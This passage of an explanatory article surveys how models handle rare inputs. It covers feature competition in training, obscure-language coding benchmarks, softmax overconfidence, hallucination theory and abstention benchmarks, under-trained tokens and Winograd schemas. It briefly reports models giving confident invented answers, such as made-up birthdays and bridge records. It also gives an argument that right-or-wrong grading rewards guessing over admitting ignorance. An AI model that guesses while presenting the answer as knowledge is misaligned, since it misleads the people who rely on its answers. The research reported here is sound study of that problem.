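which Huang and colleagues call its *utility*. They prove that the best network with room for N features keeps the N features with the highest utility.

Suppose there are two tasks, one making up 95 percent of the examples and the other 5 percent. Each task has five features, with weights 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25.

| Weight of the feature | Utility in the common task | Utility in the rare task |
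|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.050 |
| 1/4 | 0.238 | 0.013 |
| 1/9 | 0.106 | 0.006 |
| 1/16 | 0.059 | 0.003 |
| 1/25 | 0.038 | 0.002 |

The four highest utilities all belong to features of the common task, so a network with room for four features keeps none of the rare task's features. The fifth highest utility, 0.050, belongs to the rare task's most important feature, so making room for one more feature removes 68 percent of the error on the rare task.

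A developer who looks only at the average error might miss the problem, because the network with four features removes 92 percent of that error while doing no better on the rare task than if it had never trained on it. More data from the same mix would not help, since the frequencies and weights, and therefore the ranking, would stay the same. But if the rare task's share rose from 5 to 6 percent, its first feature would have a utility of 0.060, just above the 0.05875 of the common task's fourth feature, and the network would keep it without any extra room.

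The ranking describes the best possible network, and Huang and colleagues also studied how training reaches it. When a batch contains examples of the rare task, the algorithm adjusts the weights and the network begins to learn the feature. In a small network, the following batches of common examples reverse those adjustments, because it is still more useful to store more of the common task in the same weights. By the time rare examples appear again, almost none of the earlier progress remains. Huang and colleagues call this an "update-and-forget loop".

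A larger network has room for the important features of the common tasks. Once it has learned them, little error remains on those tasks, so they produce only small updates. The network then retains what it learned from a rare example until the next one arrives, and progress can accumulate.

The team tested this account of forgetting by withholding a rare task for a fixed number of training steps and then supplying all the missed examples in one batch, so the total number of examples stayed the same. Longer gaps hurt networks of every size, but small ones much more.

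### Artificial tasks in ordinary training text

Huang and colleagues then used the OLMo software to train language models with between 4 million and 4 billion weights on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted examples of two artificial tasks that the text was unlikely to contain already. Each example consisted of two arbitrary tokens and an answer. In one task, the answer depended on which token came first in a hidden order. The other task was modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock.

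Each task had 10,000 possible examples. The team used half for training and kept the rest for testing. Across training runs, the frequency ranged from roughly a thousand examples per batch to one example every ten batches.

The larger models learned rarer tasks than the smaller ones did, and each model learned the more frequent tasks first. Only the larger models that saw modular addition examples often enough went on to solve pairs they had not trained on. The loss on the task was higher when the team inserted 100 examples every 100 batches instead of one in every batch, although the total number was the same.

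The team also measured how much ordinary text disturbed the neurons that handled the comparison task. In the model with 20 million weights, updates from ordinary text had an average similarity of 0.10 to the direction the task required, but this varied widely from batch to batch. In the model with a billion weights, the similarity was practically zero, so learning from ordinary text barely affected these neurons.

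The experiments support the theory for models of up to 4 billion weights. Huang and colleagues did not test much larger models or models trained for unusually long. They varied only the frequency of the inserted tasks because the complexity of a natural task is hard to define. They also present competition for space as one cause among several. Real tasks share more features than the simplified theory allows. For example, a network that learns alphabetical order from sorting lists can also use it in a cipher, so the frequency of a task's name may understate the model's practice with its parts.

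Larger models should therefore handle rare cases better, but at any size some features will fall below the cut-off. Huang and colleagues suggest that adding examples of a wanted task may take fewer resources than enlarging the model. This is practical only for tasks a developer has thought of.

### Programming in obscure languages

Asking for a program in an obscure language makes the task less familiar without changing the underlying problem. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 short problems and asked five models to solve them in five such languages, each of which can express any computation that Python can. The problems range from adding two numbers to classical algorithms, such as finding the longest increasing sequence in a list. A solution counted only if it passed all six tests.

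The best models solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript. For each obscure language, the table gives the best result any model achieved with any of five prompting methods. It also lists the number of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub tagged with that language, as a rough measure of familiarity. Python has 684,596 tagged projects.

| Language | What a program looks like | Tagged projects | Best score |
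|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands that act on a row of memory cells | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | Symbols on a grid, which the computer can read in several directions | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | Functions applied to other functions | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | Dialogue in the form of a play | 11 | 2.5% |

The models solved only problems from the easiest of four levels. They always had the language's documentation, and adding three worked examples raised accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. The best result came from GPT-5.4, which could run its program, read the error messages and try again up to five times.

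GPT-5.4 usually wrote Brainfuck and Befunge-98 programs that ran, but many of them did the wrong thing. In the other three languages, 70 to 100 percent of its attempts failed before they could run. Models asked for a Whitespace program often added visible characters, such as an English introduction, even when explicitly told not to.

### Whether the languages are simply hard

These languages are rare partly because their inventors made them awkward to use. A low score could therefore reflect difficulty as much as unfamiliarity. Sharma and Chopra describe the benchmark as hard for language models by construction, and they attribute this more to the exotic syntax than to the lack of training data.

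They respond to the objection by noting that AI systems had by then won medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and improved on long-standing algorithms, so difficulty alone does not usually push their scores close to zero. They add that models also do well in Rust and other less common mainstream languages. But the Olympiad results only show that models can solve hard problems, which the perfect scores in Python had already shown for these 80 problems. The comparison with Rust is more relevant, but Rust is both more common and far more convenient than Brainfuck.

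The scores in the table do not follow familiarity closely either. Befunge-98 has the highest score but fewer tagged projects than Whitespace or Brainfuck, and Whitespace has the lowest score despite having more tagged projects than Shakespeare. Resemblance to a familiar language may also matter. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, which Sharma and Chopra cite, reports an earlier test in which examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a compact relative of Python, from 16.7 to 30.8 percent.

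Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that they have not proved scarcity is the cause. They write that proving it would require inventing a small language and varying how much of it a model sees in training while keeping its syntax equally complex. Huang and colleagues did something similar with their inserted tasks and found that frequency clearly made a difference, but those tasks were much simpler than writing a program.

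### What coding agents did with the same problems

A few months later, models scored much higher on the same problems, which showed that they could overcome most of this difficulty while working. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the problems to coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. The agents could test their code without limit and had three official submissions per problem. The study left out Unlambda because its programs ran too slowly.

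| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70% | 80% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5% | 5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5% |

In the earlier test, GPT-5.4 solved no Whitespace problems. Its new score shows that it was able to program in an unfamiliar language. But better tools helped some models more than others. The same six agents scored within 7 percentage points of one another on SWE-Bench Verified, a standard test with real Python projects, but their averages on the obscure languages ranged from 11 to nearly 100 percent.

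The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate code in the unfamiliar languages Brainfuck and Befunge-98 instead of writing it directly. They then tested and corrected the Python. When asked to add two numbers in Brainfuck, Claude Opus 4.6 first submitted a 1,884-character program it wrote directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-character output passed every test.

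Sharma and colleagues tested how much this strategy mattered by forbidding it. On Brainfuck, GPT-5.4's score fell from 79 of the 80 problems to 29, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 64 to 27. Generators in JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well as Python ones in most cases, so the advantage came from using a familiar language. The ban barely affected results in Whitespace and Shakespeare, where the agents could write working programs directly.

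These results partly support the objection that the languages are hard by design. Even with unlimited testing, the best agents solved little more than a third of the Brainfuck problems by hand, and a program that needs thousands of symbols to add two numbers would be hard for anyone to keep track of. But the agents succeeded by turning the unfamiliar task into a familiar one, which suggests that familiarity mattered too. Sharma and colleagues no longer claim that the languages are formally outside the training distribution, since they cannot inspect the training data of commercial models.

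A written description of the strategy was not enough for the weaker agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved only 12 of 80 Brainfuck problems with the description, but it solved 64 when the team supplied ready-made Python components for building generators, without any solutions. With the components, GPT-5.4 mini improved from 5 to 53, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 7.

A model with access to Python can handle a shift of 12 in the same way. It can write a few lines of code that shift the letters by rule, whether or not the result is a common sentence. McCoy and colleagues proposed this kind of remedy in 2024. It works for tasks that a program can carry out exactly, provided the model recognises that it needs one, but many everyday questions can't be answered by such a procedure.

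## What a model outputs when it has little to go on

A model has to output something even when it is asked for a stranger's birthday or shown a photograph unlike any in its training data. An image classifier usually picks one answer from a fixed list and gives it a probability. A language model may invent a fact or reply that it doesn't know. No code can work out a stranger's birthday, whereas a few lines of code can shift letters by 12 places without any examples.

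### Confidence that grows with distance

A classifier computes a score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The highest probability is the classifier's *confidence*. Suppose there are two classes with scores 2a and a, and that a grows in proportion to the size of the input. The confidence is then

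e^(2a) / (e^(2a) + e^a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a)).

With two classes, softmax probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 73 percent. In this example, multiplying every pixel value by five widens the gap to 5 and raises that probability to over 99 percent, even though it adds no evidence about what the picture shows.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for a very common type of network, confidence approaches 100 percent as an input moves away from the training data in almost every direction. The network's units, called *rectified linear units* or ReLUs, output a weighted sum of their inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. As long as the same units are active (non-zero), each class's score is a linear function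 of the input plus a constant. The possible sets of active units divide the space of inputs into a finite number of convex regions, so an input that moves outwards in a straight line eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where every score changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, the gap between the top score and the others keeps growing, which pushes the confidence towards 100 percent.

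Adjusting the output afterwards does not solve the problem. Dividing all the scores by a constant only means the input must be larger to reach the same confidence, and a rule that rejects low-confidence answers misses these cases. A different design, such as a *radial basis function* network, can help. Its scores depend on the distance to stored examples and fade to zero far from all of them, so every class gets the same probability there. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitable extra class to an ordinary network also prevents the problem.

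Pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem does not directly apply to real images. Hein and colleagues therefore also measured confidence on ordinary images from outside the training distribution. Both networks in the table chose among ten classes, so a network with no information about the answer should have a confidence of 10 percent.

| Network trained on | Input | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
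| Handwritten digits | New digits | 99% |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 82% |
| Handwritten digits | Pictures of clothing | 65% |
| Handwritten digits | Smoothed random noise | 46% |
| Small photographs of animals and vehicles | New photographs of the same kinds | 95% |
| Small photographs of animals and vehicles | House numbers | 80% |
| Small photographs of animals and vehicles | Smoothed random noise | 83% |

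The team lowered these figures by training the networks to give every class equal probability on noise images. With the stronger of their two methods, the digit network's confidence fell to 10 percent on noise but was still 75 percent on handwritten letters. Letters share strokes with digits, and training on noise does little to help a network distinguish a "B" from an 8.

### Drift towards the average answer

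In the table, confidence on unfamiliar images is too high, but lower than on familiar ones. The lower confidence reflects a general pattern that Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. As inputs became less like the training data, the outputs often moved towards a single constant answer. This was close to the answer that would minimise average loss for a model that could not see the input. For a classifier, that loss-minimising answer gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data.

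The team tested this on eight datasets with several kinds of change, such as blurred faces, sketches in place of photographs, and product reviews by new customers. They also traced the cause to a signal that shrinks as it passes through the network's layers. Each layer of a trained network responds strongly to certain patterns in its input, and unfamiliar images often lack the patterns that familiar ones tend to contain. The output for an unfamiliar image therefore comes mostly from the *biases*, which are constants that the network adds regardless of the input. In the networks the team examined, these constants produced roughly the average answer.

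The two findings are compatible because both depend on the size of the signal that reaches the last layers. Scaling up an input enlarges the signal without limit, whereas an input of normal size but an unfamiliar kind usually produces a weaker one. Unfamiliar inputs that happen to contain a pattern the network uses are exceptions to the drift. Kang and colleagues trained a network to estimate people's ages from photographs, and it gave higher ages when they added speckled noise. They suggest that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Adversarial images, which an attacker designs to cause errors, also produced stronger signals and moved the output away from the average.

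An average answer can still be a confident one. If 95 percent of the scans in a training set show healthy patients, the average answer to a strange scan is "healthy" with 95 percent confidence. Developers can change this by choosing a different loss. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action, with 1 point for naming the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so abstaining has the highest average reward. This network abstained more often as its inputs became stranger. A standard classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the right answer in its training data.

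### Facts that appear once in the training text

A language model also computes probabilities, but its users normally see only the resulting text. If a model spreads its probability over all 365 possible birthdays, its reply still contains a single date and doesn't show how low that date's probability was.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. Plausible false statements like these are called *hallucinations*.

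Birthdays follow no pattern, so learning a million of them does not help a model predict the next. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears in many texts, but another person's may appear only in an obituary. Suppose 20 percent of the birthday statements in a training set give a birthday that appears there only once. By the Good-Turing rule, about 20 percent of new statements from the same source would concern people whose birthdays the training set does not contain. A base model imitates its source, so it writes such statements about as often as the source does. It has to guess the dates, and 364 guesses in 365 are wrong. Kalai and Santosh Vempala first proved a bound of this kind in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

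The newer version covers questions as well as free text, and allows "I don't know" as a reply. Let s be the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, N the number of training examples, and E the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. With a probability of at least 99 percent, a base model's error rate is at least

s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

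For birthdays, E is 364. If s is 0.20, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the bound is about 0.18. The term δ measures one kind of miscalibration, using all the statements to which the model gives more than a certain probability. It is the difference between their total probability under the model and their total share of the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by rescaling these probabilities.

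The proof relates writing true statements to recognising them. In the simple case without questions, there are V valid statements and E false ones. One can turn the model into a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. If c is this classifier's error rate on a test in which half the statements come from the training distribution and half are random false ones, then 2c is the share of valid statements it rejects plus the share of false statements it accepts.

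- Each false statement that the classifier accepts has a probability above 1/E under the model, so the share of false statements accepted is at most the total probability that the model gives them.
- The share of valid statements rejected differs by at most δ from the total probability that the model gives to everything the classifier rejects. That total consists of the probability of the rejected false statements and at most V/E for the rejected valid ones.

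Together, these add up to no more than the model's error rate plus V/E plus δ, which gives

error rate ≥ 2c − V/E − δ.

If nobody can tell the valid statements from the false ones, c is close to one half, and almost everything the model writes on the subject is false.

### What the bound assumes

The bound applies to facts that are random and independent of one another. It doesn't cover a person's nationality, for example, because a name often suggests it. It also doesn't explain errors on questions that have a learnable rule. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten attempts, but DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

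Kalai and colleagues also assume that the training text contains no errors and that users' questions follow the same distribution as those in training. Neither assumption is realistic, but they expect that dropping them would raise the error rate. The original version also uses an unusual definition of truth, in which a statement counts as a fact if the source of the training text could produce it (*Innovation*, 2026). For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement missing from Wikipedia would count as a hallucination.

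The most important condition is that δ is small, which is typical of base models but not necessarily of the assistants built from them. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database and a calculator and replied "I don't know" to everything else. The bound therefore does not make hallucination inevitable for an assistant, and later training must partly explain why it guesses.

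### Why grading keeps models guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this scoring, a guess with any chance of being right, even 1 in 365, has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

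They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The table gives the expected score of a guess. Abstaining always scores zero.

| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (t = 50%) | Penalty of 9 (t = 90%) |
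|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The penalty of 4 that Kang and colleagues used for images corresponds to a threshold of 80 percent. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) applies a similar idea in reinforcement learning. Its prompts indicate the reward for answering "I don't know", which varies between prompts.

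Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who optimise models for ordinary benchmarks keep them in a permanent "test-taking" mode. These benchmarks create an incentive to guess because they score a guess higher than an admission of ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues did not measure how much of the guessing in actual models this incentive causes. Access to a search engine reduces hallucination, but the incentive remains because a guess still scores better when the search finds nothing.

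### Features for known and unknown names

Some models contain internal signals that distinguish names they have facts about from names they don't. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two small Gemma 2 models from Google for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then used *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that break a model's internal values into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

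Across all four categories, one feature was active almost only for known names and another almost only for unknown ones. The first responded to the film "12 Angry Men" and the second to "20 Angry Men", which does not exist. "Yellow Submarine" and "Turquoise Submarine" produced the same contrast. The team found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta.

To test whether these features affect behaviour, the team changed their strength while the smaller Gemma model answered 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline nearly every question, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. Removing the feature from the network's weights sharply reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly on average, but it did lead the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a non-existent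 player it had previously declined to answer a question about. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

The features affect how the network retrieves facts. When the unknown-name feature is strong, the parts of the network that normally collect facts about a name give less weight to that name. The features already existed in the base model, so fine-tuning apparently connected them to the new behaviour of declining to answer.

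*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces a related mechanism that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. The model declines to answer by default, and features for familiar subjects suppress that default. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, the model declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, a made-up person, until the researchers artificially activated signals of familiarity. It then began to invent an answer.

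The same thing can happen without intervention if a name is only half familiar. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* describes how the model may recognise a name, which switches off the refusal, but lack the fact requested. A model may therefore be more likely to invent a birthday for a moderately well-known person than for a stranger. Kalai's birthday could be such a case, since his name appears on many papers that do not mention when he was born.

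So recognising a name is an imperfect guide to whether an answer will be right. Ferrando and colleagues found a separate feature in an earlier Gemma model that was more directly related to errors. Comparing its strength on a right and a wrong answer identified the wrong one about 73 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. Asking a model directly may not help much. When the team asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew a name, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names.

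### How often current models abstain

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduces a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis that measures knowledge and abstention together. The questions cover expert-level facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A right answer raises the score, a wrong answer lowers it, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged. The company also reports a *hallucination rate*, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right.

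Claude Fable 5.2 was the most accurate model in the December 2026 results for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, answering 79 percent of the questions correctly. Its overall score of 67 implies that it answered about 12 percent wrong, which is more than half of the questions it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of only 8 percent, so a model does not need broad knowledge to avoid wrong answers.

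Models have improved quickly on this test. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero in November 2025. The other 36 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. By April 2026, the best accuracy was 57 percent and the lowest hallucination rate was 17 percent, according to Artificial Analysis. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the new version, so the rise in accuracy is probably larger than the figures suggest.

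A model can abstain often without abstaining on the right questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, then replaced the correct option with another wrong one. When the correct option was available, abstention rates ranged from zero for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63 percent for ChatGPT Astra, with the Claude models at 36 to 49 percent and the Gemini models at about 6 percent. Removing the correct option raised these rates by only 5 percentage points on average, much less than the range across models. The increase was statistically significant for just two models.

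Models also decline to answer in different ways. *DeclineCraft* (2026) separates replies that admit ignorance from those that reject the premise of the question. On questions the models could not answer, 32 percent of replies rejected the premise when the models had no documents to consult, and 14 percent did after one search. A reply that rejects the premise makes a stronger claim than "I don't know", and that claim is false if the question is about a real event that happened after training.

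A model may need to abstain because it lacks knowledge, but also because a question lacks context, has a false premise, is ambiguous or has no known answer yet. AbstentionBench includes questions of all these kinds, along with answerable ones so that a model can't do well by declining everything. According to *PhantomBench* (2026), AbstentionBench showed that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. PhantomBench itself tests models on concepts that do not exist, much as people once put nonsense questions to OpenAI's GPT-3, and finds that a model's behaviour on them reliably predicts its behaviour on rare real concepts.

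### Words in the vocabulary that training left out

A model can have almost no information even about a word in its own vocabulary. Before training, developers build a *tokenizer*, a program that splits text into tokens from a fixed list. A common method starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces that often occur together in a sample of text. A string that is common in that sample but rare in the training data gets its own token, and the model has very few examples to learn it from. An ordinary new word causes less trouble because the tokenizer splits it into pieces that appeared in other words during training.

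The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which can trigger strange or garbled replies in models that have a token for it. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find such tokens automatically. A model stores a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, for each token. In many models, training adjusts a token's input embedding only when the token appears, apart from a small general pull towards zero. Tokens that rarely appear in training therefore tend to have unusually small embeddings. Land and Bartolo prompted each model to repeat the 2 percent of tokens that looked most suspicious. They counted a token as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1 percent where it should have been the obvious next token.

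| Model | Tokens in the vocabulary | Confirmed under-trained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 178 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 |

Under-trained tokens typically made up between 0.1 and 1 percent of the vocabulary. Many were fragments of usernames or program code. Some were left over from merging shorter tokens into longer ones. For example, the GPT-2 tokenizer has tokens for both "TheNitromeFan" and "TheNitrome", but the shorter one rarely appears because the tokenizer normally merges it into the longer one.

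GPT-NeoX and OLMo use essentially the same tokenizer, which was built from GPT-NeoX's training data. OLMo was trained on different data and has almost 18 times as many under-trained tokens. OLMo's training data are public, so Land and Bartolo could also count how often each token occurred in them. The counts closely tracked the measurements of the embeddings, from tokens that never appeared in the data to the most common ones.

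## Left-field questions as a test, from Levesque's crocodile to GPT-3

A token such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" can expose a gap in a model's training, but people rarely type one. A question made of common words can be just as unfamiliar to the model. In a 2013 lecture at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, the computer scientist Hector Levesque asked, "Could a crocodile run a steeplechase?" This is a *left-field question*, one that almost nobody has asked before but that people can answer at once from ordinary knowledge. It is also a *probe*, an input that testers use to learn how a model reaches its answers. Levesque wanted to know what a program would have to do to answer it correctly.

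### Two routes to "no"

A steeplechase is a race over hedges and other obstacles. *On Our Best Behaviour* (Levesque, 2014), the published version of the lecture, describes how a person might reason that a crocodile could not run one because its legs are too short to jump the hedges.

A program can reach the same answer without using any facts about legs or hedges. It searches a large collection of text for crocodiles in steeplechases, finds none, and applies the rule that anything absent from the text does not happen. Levesque called this kind of method a "cheap trick."

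The two routes lead to different answers if the question is about a gazelle. There is probably no text about gazelles in steeplechases either, so the trick still produces "no". Someone who thinks about the animal's long legs and the height of the hedges will say yes. The crocodile and gazelle questions are a *minimal pair*, two inputs that differ by one small edit that changes the right answer.

The trick is a shortcut, like using grass to recognise cows. Most bizarre events that nobody has written about do not happen, so "no" is usually right, and a program using the trick would do well on a test made up only of questions like the crocodile one. Adding the gazelle question rules out this trick but not all others. A program that merely associates gazelles with running and jumping could get both questions right without taking the hedges into account.

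Levesque argued that a science of AI should study what intelligent behaviour depends on, which a good imitation can leave unexplained. He denied that the success of shallow tricks shows that intelligence itself is a bag of tricks, or that behaviour is too weak a basis for judging intelligence.

He gave three rules for writing questions that are hard to answer with tricks. First, searching a large body of text should not be enough to find the answer. Second, the questions should avoid common patterns. Even if no web page compares two particular people's ages, a program can answer any question of the form "Is X older than Y?" by looking up their birth dates. Third, the writer should check that the word order, vocabulary or grammar doesn't accidentally give the answer away.

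Levesque also argued that a single example can matter however rare it is. People can answer the crocodile question the first time they hear it, and an explanation of human intelligence has to account for that ability. An explanation based on having met many similar questions does not. A developer who wants a low average error can still ignore the question, because users will hardly ever ask it, and one wrong answer does not show how often a program fails.

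### Winograd schemas

Levesque had already proposed a more systematic test in 2010. He named it after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained an early example. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern presented it as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. They objected that chatbots in such contests got by on jokes, wordplay and evasion. Their test prevents this by asking questions with only two possible answers.

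A *Winograd schema* is a pair of sentences that differ in one or two words and contain a pronoun that refers to something different in each. The best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. The test uses one randomly chosen sentence from each pair. A rule that ignores the changed word, such as always picking the noun nearest the pronoun, gives the same answer to both sentences, so it is right half the time on average.

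Some pairs fail as tests because the changed word gives the answer away. Levesque and his co-authors rejected "The women stopped taking the pills because they were [pregnant/carcinogenic]" because pills can't be pregnant and women can't be carcinogenic. They also rejected a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because it is going so "fast", since racecars and speed are often mentioned together in text. Replacing the racecar with a delivery truck avoids the problem.

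In his lecture, Levesque used a schema to show why background knowledge matters. If a large ball crashes right through a table because "it" was made of styrofoam, "it" must be the table, but if "it" was made of steel, "it" must be the ball. He then replaced the material with the made-up name XYZZY, which leaves a reader guessing. The reader can work out the answer after learning that XYZZY is 98 percent air, but not after learning that it is a trademarked product, that it is usually white or that a Swede invented it.

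A person needs to hear that fact only once to use it in a sentence about balls and tables. Because the name is made up, a program also can't rely on how often it has seen "styrofoam" near "table". It might still succeed by linking "air", a word in the new fact, with things that break.

Because a guess is right half the time, Levesque proposed a score that penalises errors. For N questions, of which W are answered wrongly, it is

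max(0, N − k · W) / N,

where k sets the size of the penalty. With 25 questions and k = 5, three errors give (25 − 15)/25 = 0.4, although 88 percent of the answers are right. Five errors already reduce the score to zero. A program that guesses every answer has only about one chance in 2,200 of scoring above zero.

### How language models came to pass

The schemas at first seemed much too hard for machines. Six systems entered the only competition, held in 2016, and the best of them got 58 percent of 60 pronoun problems right. Three years later, language models were close to human accuracy. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts this history. Davis and Morgenstern, who co-wrote it, had helped to design the test. The 2018 result in the table comes from *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) and is for a slightly larger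 version of the collection than the other results.

| Date | Accuracy on the original schemas |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 57.1% |
| May 2019 | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | 90.1% |

A language model can answer a schema without a component designed for pronouns. One method is to replace "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and choose the version the model rates as more probable. Researchers raised accuracy further by fine-tuning models on similar problems. The system that reached 90.1 percent was a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on a collection of about 44,000 sentences, which the system's developers had paid online workers to write. Under Levesque's formula with k = 5, it would score about 0.5, while every system in the 2016 competition would have scored zero.

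Some schemas were easier than intended, which partly explains the success. In one of them, a tree falls through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired or removed. People often write about repairing roofs and seldom about repairing trees, so counting word pairs can be enough to find the answer. Kocijan and colleagues cite an analysis that found 37 such sentences among 273. But a system that solved all 37 and guessed on the others would score only about 57 percent. To reach 90.1 percent, it would also need to solve at least 209 of the remaining 236, so these flaws cannot explain most of the success.

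Other researchers changed the form of the task, the training data and the scoring to remove further flaws, and found that accuracy fell significantly. Kocijan and colleagues also report that models that chose the right noun often could not give, or even pick out, a correct explanation for their choice. These results are for models fine-tuned for the task and do not cover later successes by models without such training.

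The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted this outcome in a February 2011 email to Davis, warning that the challenge would attract clever brute-force techniques for one narrow kind of sentence without addressing the problem of understanding. Eduard Hovy, a language researcher, said that same year that a smart graduate student could probably solve it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that reached 72.5 percent.

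In 2012, Levesque and colleagues wrote that only the use of background knowledge could explain people's ability to answer. Kocijan and colleagues accept that it was a mistake to assume the same of machines, which may solve a problem by a different method. They also say that the collection of schemas covered too little of common sense, with almost nothing on what one person believes about another's beliefs, or on how rigid and flexible objects interact. This was partly because good schemas are hard to write; Davis managed about three an hour.

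Kocijan and colleagues also argue that questions with a single short answer are easy to mark, but that a system can learn to do well on them without being good at much else. They suggest longer tasks, such as free answers about an extended document, or a conversation in which a tester can follow up. Either would be harder to mark consistently, which was the problem with the Turing test that the schemas were meant to solve.

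### Nonsense questions for GPT-3

In 2022, Hofstadter and David Bender used the more open-ended approach, putting absurd questions to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released two years earlier. Slides published by the National Academies reproduce two of them. Asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, GPT-3 answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, it answered October 2016. Hofstadter and Bender concluded that there was a "mind-boggling hollowness" beneath GPT-3's flashy surface.

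The argument is that anyone who knows what a bridge is and how big one is will notice that the question makes no sense. But GPT-3 might have had this knowledge and still answered as if the question made sense. It continued text in the way its training data suggested, and a question starting with "When was" is usually followed by a date. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this by telling GPT-3 to answer real questions and to reply "yo be real" to nonsense. The poster flipped a coin to decide which kind of question to ask next, and GPT-3 reliably told the two apart.

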